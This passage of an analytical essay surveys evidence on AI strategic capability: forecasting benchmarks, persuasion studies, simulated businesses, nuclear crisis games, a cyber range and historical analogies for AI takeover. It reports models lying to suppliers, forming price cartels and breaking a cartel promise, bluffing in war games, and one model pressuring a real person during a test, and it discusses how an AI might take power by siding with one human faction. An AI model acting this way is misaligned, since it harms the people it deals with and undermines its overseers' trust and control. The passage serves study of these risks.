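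The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered other questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the institute for comparing improving AI systems with a single set of forecasts from people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it has a point about teams, which consistently outperformed individuals in the randomised trials it cites. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, put the average at about eight superforecasters per question, against 16 or more in even the company's most basic commercial work, where they also challenge one another's reasoning. ForecastBench has not tested AI against the best groups of humans, which is Weinstein-Raun's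 standard.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### How much do they add to the market price?

An AI can do well on market questions by repeating the market price in its prompt. The institute had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that an entrant submitting every price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the index in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

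The institute also runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus found that they scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Simply copying the price would have scored higher. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that larger models did no better. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added about ten times as much information as the models did.

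Dominus examined 527 entrants. After a correction for the number of tests, none clearly beat the market and 442 clearly did worse. Cassi and the superforecasters had the strongest evidence of beating it. Tested alone, each did so by more than chance would easily explain, but among 527 entrants a couple should look this good by luck. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

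This matters for strategy because markets cover only questions that many people want to bet on. The battery founder would like to know whether her main supplier is about to sign with a rival, but there is no public price for that. An AI that gets most of its accuracy from a crowd would be much less useful to her than one would expect from its ranking. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market in forecasting American interest-rate decisions. The AI's explanations referred to its heavy use of market trackers.

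Good human forecasters can still beat a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. Assuming the Democrat won the still undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). They also scored better if she lost. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, and the comparison did not include an AI.

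### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old human baseline by asking AI bots and its own professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. They had three days for each question and could confer. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, chose the ten bots with the best results on other questions, and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast.

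The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. The bots' average was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an average of −0.26 for the summer. The professionals were still ahead, but the gap was far too small to rule out luck.

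Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer contest and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and bots, an AI from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and a bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Because of results like these, he now thinks they are close, though he has been working with Preseen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, though there is better evidence that they equal it than that they beat it.

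AI forecasters that only match human ones could still change who uses forecasts. In July, Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. It put the probability at 7 per cent, while a human superforecaster put it at 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few institutions do it. A company using AI could afford forecasts about every supplier each quarter.

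Cheap, accurate AI forecasts have also earned some people money, at least for a while. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and competitors with similar systems were entering the market.

### Forecasts that depend on the forecaster

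Unlike ForecastBench questions, most of a strategist's questions have answers that depend on what the strategist does. For example, the battery founder needs to predict whether her competitor will cut prices again or look for a truce if she matches its price cut. She needs a forecast for each of her options but will see the result of only one. Nobody can score the other forecasts, so the methods behind ForecastBench and Metaculus would need substantial changes to test this skill. Her competitor is also trying to predict what she will do, and may change course after seeing her move. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", among the challenges that remain for AI.

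Forecasting contests supply the questions and exact rules for settling them, but the founder must also decide what to ask. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that, in its trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the political context that would make an answer useful. Newer models may do better, but no benchmark yet measures how well they write questions.

### AI against advertisements and experts

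Political campaigns can already buy advertisements, so AI has to be more persuasive than advertisements to change much. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two in a study of 12,988 online participants. Some watched a video advertisement of under a minute in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others had a text conversation with an AI that argued the same case. Compared with an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the AI models raised it by 20.3 on average. AI also did better on a second issue, the minimum wage, but the advertisement had failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study.

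Across seven models in two experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. On immigration the range was fairly narrow, from 22.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 18.8 for Grok 4. Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. An obvious weakness of the comparison with advertising is that a conversation in which the AI writes 600 words gives it many more chances to persuade than a short video has. Comparing AI with human persuaders in the same chat window is a fairer test.

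Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They published it that June as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and later added a follow-up. In the first three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

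| Human persuaders | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople chosen by tournament | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |
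| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The laypeople in the second row were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a three-week tournament to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations meant to persuade people in their careers. In every group except the random laypeople, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and depended on how close their results came to the AI's.

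Coaching produced no clear improvement in the debaters' persuasiveness. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was within the range of chance. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9.

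### Why the AI won

Most of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its lead was an advantage of software more than of strategic skill, though matching champion debaters under those limits is still a good result.

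The AI wrote more when it was not slowed down, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The rules may have slowed the humans somewhat, because the researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a library of prepared answers might do better.

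### Do changed opinions lead to action?

Several of the same researchers had already found that opinions are a poor guide to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave an extra 4.9 per cent of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

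The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, a moderate correlation can't be ruled out, but the results for individual strategies give a clearer reason to doubt that the two effects go together. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, at 16.2 points. An AI free to mix all the strategies was best at getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

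Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An agent building a political movement would need to be good at two different tasks, changing people's opinions and getting supporters to act.

In the fourth of their June experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human experts in changing opinions extended to donations. They hired 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This time the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked for petitions.

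None of these experiments tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice for a cause that most people respect.

### Paid strangers and real opponents

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. To maintain people's support, an AI would have to keep talking to them, and nobody has tested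 whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

An AI trying to persuade people would also have to get their attention. The participants were paid to sit through the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it would be hard to get people to do this elsewhere. People delete campaign messages, and platforms block accounts.

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But disagreeing with a policy is much milder than distrusting the speaker, and these people had nothing to lose by being convinced. A minister negotiating with a hostile government has plenty of reasons to suspect a trick and advisers who check each claim. Giving the minister many facts, some of them false, would probably work less well than it does on a stranger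 in a 14-minute chat.

All the persuaders were strangers to the participants. The battery founder, by contrast, deals with the same investors for years, and each promise she keeps makes the next one more believable. People who have already earned such trust may be harder for an AI to out-persuade. Over a long relationship, an AI could also build trust, or lose it when people discovered its false claims.

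Face-to-face persuasion is another gap, since a person can gauge the mood of a room or share a meal. It is unclear how much this gap matters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

No one argued the other side in these conversations, but elections, takeovers and court cases all have opponents who respond. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their AI will argue for.

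## How well do today's systems run businesses and deal with rivals?

The persuasion experiments lasted minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Running a company takes months of decisions, and suppliers, customers and competitors respond to them. Few owners would hand over a company as an experiment, so researchers mostly use simulations. By late 2026 the best models could run a simulated business at a profit, while many others went bankrupt or did worse than a few fixed rules. In simulated nuclear crises, models bluffed skilfully and nearly always escalated.

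### A start-up over 500 days

CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, simulates a company that sells software subscriptions. An AI agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and bargains with corporate customers, all by writing and running short programs. If the cash balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

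Delays and missing information make this hard. The agent pays for advertising and development straight away, but the income arrives weeks later. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations.

The researchers gave 16 models three attempts each. Only three models finished any attempt with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two attempts, both around day 190. A fixed-rule policy that uses no AI finished with $15.8 million. It never changes its prices, concentrates its marketing and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts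 capacity to recent use. The researchers roughly estimate that a perfect strategist could have made about $2.2 billion.

The rules had an advantage, however. The researchers tried different settings for them in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while running the company. Real founders don't get practice runs either, but losing to tuned rules reflects less badly on the agents than losing to untuned ones would.

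The scores also changed a great deal between two sets of results. *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gave earlier figures in which three models did beat the rules.

| Best of three attempts | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
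| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

The rules earned the same amount both times, which suggests that the simulated economy had stayed the same and something about how the agents ran had changed. With swings this large and only three attempts per model, the results are weak evidence of whether the best models do slightly better or slightly worse than the rules. The finding that most models lose money is firmer because it holds in both columns. Neither set of results covers GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

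A different benchmark has the same name. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, gave models the job of moving money between a company's divisions after hearing conflicting advice from its heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. The five models were all small or old, and the best of them, Google's Gemma-4-27B, scored 74 overall. Their plans usually respected the budget limits, with scores from 79 to 93 for validity. They did worst at judging how boldly to move the money, where scores ran from 58 to 70. Common faults were following a single adviser, playing safe when the evidence was ambiguous, and forgetting earlier decisions. (There is even a third CEO Bench, which Weichsel (2026) announced for the company Turing. It tests financial and operational office work.)

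### Eight companies in one market

The competitor in Princeton's simulation is a formula, whereas *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) placed eight companies with AI chief executives in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each company started with $500,000 in cash. Every seven days the agents revised their prices, inventory, advertising and research without seeing one another's accounts. A company's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus its starting value.

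Five of the eight models lost money on average. GPT-6 Astra made about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A fixed-rule policy lost $47,000, which put it fourth of nine. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 came last, losing $435,000 and going bankrupt in more than a third of its runs.

Even a well-run company may lose money in these markets, because eight similar companies chasing the same customers may compete away everyone's profit. For a fairer comparison, Yan and colleagues reran each market with the fixed rules in place of one model and let the other seven agents adapt. By this measure, half of the models did better than the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol beat them by about $132,000 and GPT-6 Astra by $116,000, and both beat them in all three versions of the economy that the researchers tried. This is better evidence of business skill than anything in the Princeton results, but the rules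 may have been easier to beat because Yan and colleagues had tuned them for a market of nine companies.

The two leaders had opposite effects on their rivals. The other seven companies ended up $350,000 better off in total with Astra in the market than with the rules in its place, and $221,000 worse off with Sol. Sol spent more on marketing and took more customers. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and its rivals saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales. The effects on rivals varied between runs, so these explanations are tentative. The difference matters for strategic power because a company that ruins its rivals may later have the market to itself, while one that leaves them comfortable gives them less reason to unite against it.

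### A vending machine and its suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* involves a much smaller business but a lot more bargaining. Andon Labs tests the safety of AI models, often by having them run shops. In this simulation, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run in San Francisco for a year. It has to find wholesalers online and negotiate with them by email. Some quote outrageous prices or try to change the deal, and even a reliable supplier can go out of business.

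In results from 24 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at the end of the year, $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 on average, ahead of Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Grok 4.3, a few versions earlier, had finished with $35. Newer models do not always do better, though. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives results for the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Sol and Grok finished with about a quarter less than when they ran a machine alone, and Opus 5.5 with about an eighth less.

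All three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new wholesaler that its current one charged $1.00 per soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the new wholesaler matched the invented price. It also multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a supplier as a former distributor's price list. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned the most, so although lying can pay in this simulation, a model can come first without it.

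Agents in the Arena also fixed prices. In one game from the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a blog post by Reece (2026) that quotes TechCrunch. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

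The instructions encourage ruthlessness by telling the agent that only its final bank balance counts. The models may also have treated the task as a game, since *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that those which deceived others knew they were in a simulation. People can bluff at poker without becoming swindlers, but a co-founder of Andon Labs thought the same might not be true of models, because it is less clear that they can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

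### Real customers

Andon Labs has also had AI agents run real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs staff to refill the machines.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the models more freedom. They think up their own businesses, open them to the public and compete to make the most profit. On 5 December 2026 there were 15 businesses, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten had sold nothing. Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk had the most sales, four each, and had lost $177 and $134 respectively. Exhibit Volume had lost the least, $18, and had no sales.

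New businesses usually spend before they earn, so losses this early are weak evidence of how the contest will end. They do show that the owner of a new website must first get strangers to notice it, a step that simulations tend to leave out. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, simulated customers are already walking past the machine, and their purchases depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

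### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Military and security institutions are already experimenting with AI in war games, so it matters how models handle opponents when the stakes are higher than in business. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met in six crises, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

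In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the one announced. They moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to nuclear war, and each had a number between −95 and 1,000 that was hidden from the models. Whoever chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a large enough gain won the game outright. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further by accident, and the other side could not tell that it was an accident.

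Comparing what the models announced with what they did gives a measure of deception. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the action was mild. For the most aggressive actions, it went further than announced 60 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but never adapted to the pattern. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than announced at every level of aggression, so its opponents trusted it less.

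GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a crisis had no deadline, and it lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of those games, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That warning seems sound, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

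The study became known for the figure of 95 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the headline is about nuclear threats, but the quotation from Payne is about the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. The paper gives 95 per cent for both. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals, and at least one side reached the level Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

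The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne appears to count every action numbered 450 or above, and two of those actions only threaten an all-out strike. He counts three occasions when a side made such a threat and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. The rate is also lower when each side is counted separately. Claude reached 450 or above in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into full war.

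No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, but his rules gave the models little reason to concede. The less aggressive side loses territory, and territory decides the game. The scenarios include warnings to leaders that backing down will drive away allies, or that the side that strikes first will probably survive. Nuclear strikes wear down both armies, but civilian deaths don't affect the score. Payne also reports that willingness to escalate mattered more than arsenal size, which is roughly what these rules would produce with any players. The differences between models are more informative, because all three had the same rules and GPT-5.2 still played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

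### Breaking into a network

Models are much better at hacking than at running companies. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports on attacks against a simulated company network, which its designers had hardened without planting any way in. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made millions in its best CEO-Bench run, had never succeeded. In one of the institute's July tests, a model also put pressure on a real person outside the test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

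The conditions helped the December attackers somewhat. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were watching the network. The lack of defenders matters most for judging strategy, because an undefended network, like battery chemistry, doesn't adapt to counter the person studying it.

### Strong moves, weak direction

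Across these tests, models are often good at choosing the next move but much worse at setting a long-term direction. The best agents in CEO-Bench wrote programs to estimate which customers would cancel and how much cash would be left in several scenarios. Yet Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early and had no customers left by the middle of its best run. The older Opus 4.7 reacted to trouble by spending less and waiting, and finished its best run with $71,000 of its original $1 million. In a similar business simulation, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below MBA students, partly because the models exploited the core business and invested too little in future growth.

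GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent price cut was a similar move. It was clever for a day or two, but the other sellers could see the new price and had no reason to believe Sol's next promise. The battery founder's rivals would remember a trick like that for years.

One likely cause is feedback. According to The Decoder, the Princeton researchers point out that agents are improving fastest at tasks with a clear goal and quick results. A programmer knows within seconds whether the code runs, and a hacker knows whether the password worked. In business, a price rise in March may lead to cancellations in May, by which time the company has also changed its advertising and the economy has slowed. Such a result is hard to learn from, and presumably just as hard to train a model on.

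Hidden information and a market that reacts seem to hurt the models' performance as much as a long time horizon does. When the Princeton researchers cut their simulation to 50 days, no model finished with a profit in the later results, and only GPT-5.5 had done so in the earlier ones. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tried it with.

### How much is due to the simulations?

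Some of the weakness in long-term direction may come from the software around the model. CEO-Bench and CEO Arena wipe the agent's working memory every simulated week, leaving only the notes it has written for itself. A human chief executive would probably also struggle to maintain long-term direction that way. The Princeton researchers did this because the existing software they tried could not manage 500 days of records reliably.

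The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on a set of puzzle games with the official software. Its score tripled with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the older parts of its record. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and gains on puzzle games may not carry over to running a company. But if memory is a large part of what holds models back in business, better software could considerably improve an AI chief executive without a better model. Software can also make performance worse, as it did when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted CEO-Bench inside popular tools for programmers.

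Fixed end dates distort the results as well. CEO-Bench scores only the cash held on the last day, so customers who would have stayed for another five years add nothing to the score. GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 and still came second. Doing so may have been sensible under this scoring rule, though it would be a strange way to run a real company.

Other features of the simulations make the models look better than they are. Another AI plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and the Princeton researchers criticised this because such a supplier may reward promises that no real wholesaler would believe. They used fixed formulas instead, but their simulated company's product is only a single quality score. To keep costs down, they also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising, which the battery founder spent her first year on.

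None of the business simulations tests whether an agent can hire people, work out which to trust, and keep them for years. Those skills are central to Weinstein-Raun's definition, and an agent could come first in every simulation without them.

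## How much power does better strategy bring?

A future model might overcome the weaknesses of the simulated chief executives and plan better over the years than any board or general staff. How much more it could achieve would still depend on how much skill affects the outcome. A much better chess player wins nearly every game, while skill doesn't help at roulette. Business, politics and war lie somewhere in between, and people who study AI disagree about where.

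### Small forces that took over large societies

The usual evidence that better strategy brings great power comes from three sixteenth-century conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, described them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published in 2020 by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI. He argued that an AI would not have to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over the world.

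Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage, and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the capital, rose up and drove him out. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and won.

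Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him, and later through puppets, though the Spanish did not fully dominate the region until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese. By 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

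Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, thanks to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, whereas the Incas had never dealt with such invaders. The Spaniards won even while fighting one another. Kokotajlo concludes that an advantage like that of Cortés might be enough for an AI, which could use it by advising one group of humans against another. The AI would not need godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

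### Allies, disease and luck

Historians now describe these events differently. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge armies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the force that took Tenochtitlan. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, considers that the conquest would have been impossible without Native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and gave Cortés warriors, food and, after his retreat, a refuge.

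These allies had their own aims. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the cities it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect Spain to rule them directly. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Matthew Restall goes further and, according to the history site HistoryNet, regards Cortés as "a mediocre captain" with incredible luck, whose main achievement was surviving a civil war among indigenous peoples.

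If Restall is right, the Mexican case is evidence of how far an outsider can rise by being useful to one side of an existing conflict, but we can learn little from it about how much power strategic skill brings. This is not reassuring, because an AI might then gain considerable power without being a brilliant strategist.

Disease is the other rival explanation. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that Europeans conquered the Americas mainly because people there had no immunity to smallpox and other Old World diseases. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma during the war, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Barnett also noted that Europeans could not conquer African states until the late nineteenth century, though many had technology no better than that of the Aztecs. That comparison weakens strategic skill as an explanation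 as well as technology, since Europeans presumably had both in Africa too.

Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after some of this reading, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply is the example of Afonso, who had no epidemic or civil war to help him.

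But Afonso captured ports rather than empires. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. They deferred to strong Asian and African states, and they dominated the sea largely because local rulers cared little about fighting or trading there. On this account, Afonso took something valuable that the great land powers had not bothered to defend. An AI might also find something valuable and undefended, perhaps in some part of finance, but taking it would still leave the AI far from ruling a country.

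The three cases also leave out failures. Kokotajlo denies picking only the successes and says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts, but one of the books in Dyck's review is about Pedro de Alvarado's disastrous expedition to win a share of Peru. Kokotajlo also grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a large state. The conquests show that an actor can start with few resources and control a far larger society within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence that superior strategy was the reason.

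### Does intelligence help with long-term plans?

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman took the opposite view to Kokotajlo's in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. An engineer can test a program or a bridge design before people use it, but nobody can confidently assess a ten-year company strategy until the company has followed it. They call AI that does the first kind of work "short-term" and AI that pursues distant goals of its own "long-term".

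They expect short-term AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much else, and for the sake of argument they accept that someone will build a capable long-term AI. They think humans would lose control only if, in several key fields, AIs with long-term goals were the only powerful ones. If short-term AIs are powerful there too, people can use them for research, engineering and defence, and choose the direction themselves. The relevant contest is therefore between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI.

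Barak and Edelman expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. So many people and organisations affect the outcome that, beyond some point, the most sophisticated analysis predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. Skill at long-term planning is also hard to train. If every step of a task carries some risk of a dead end, an agent's chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, it would get through ten steps 60 per cent of the time but a hundred steps only 0.6 per cent of the time.

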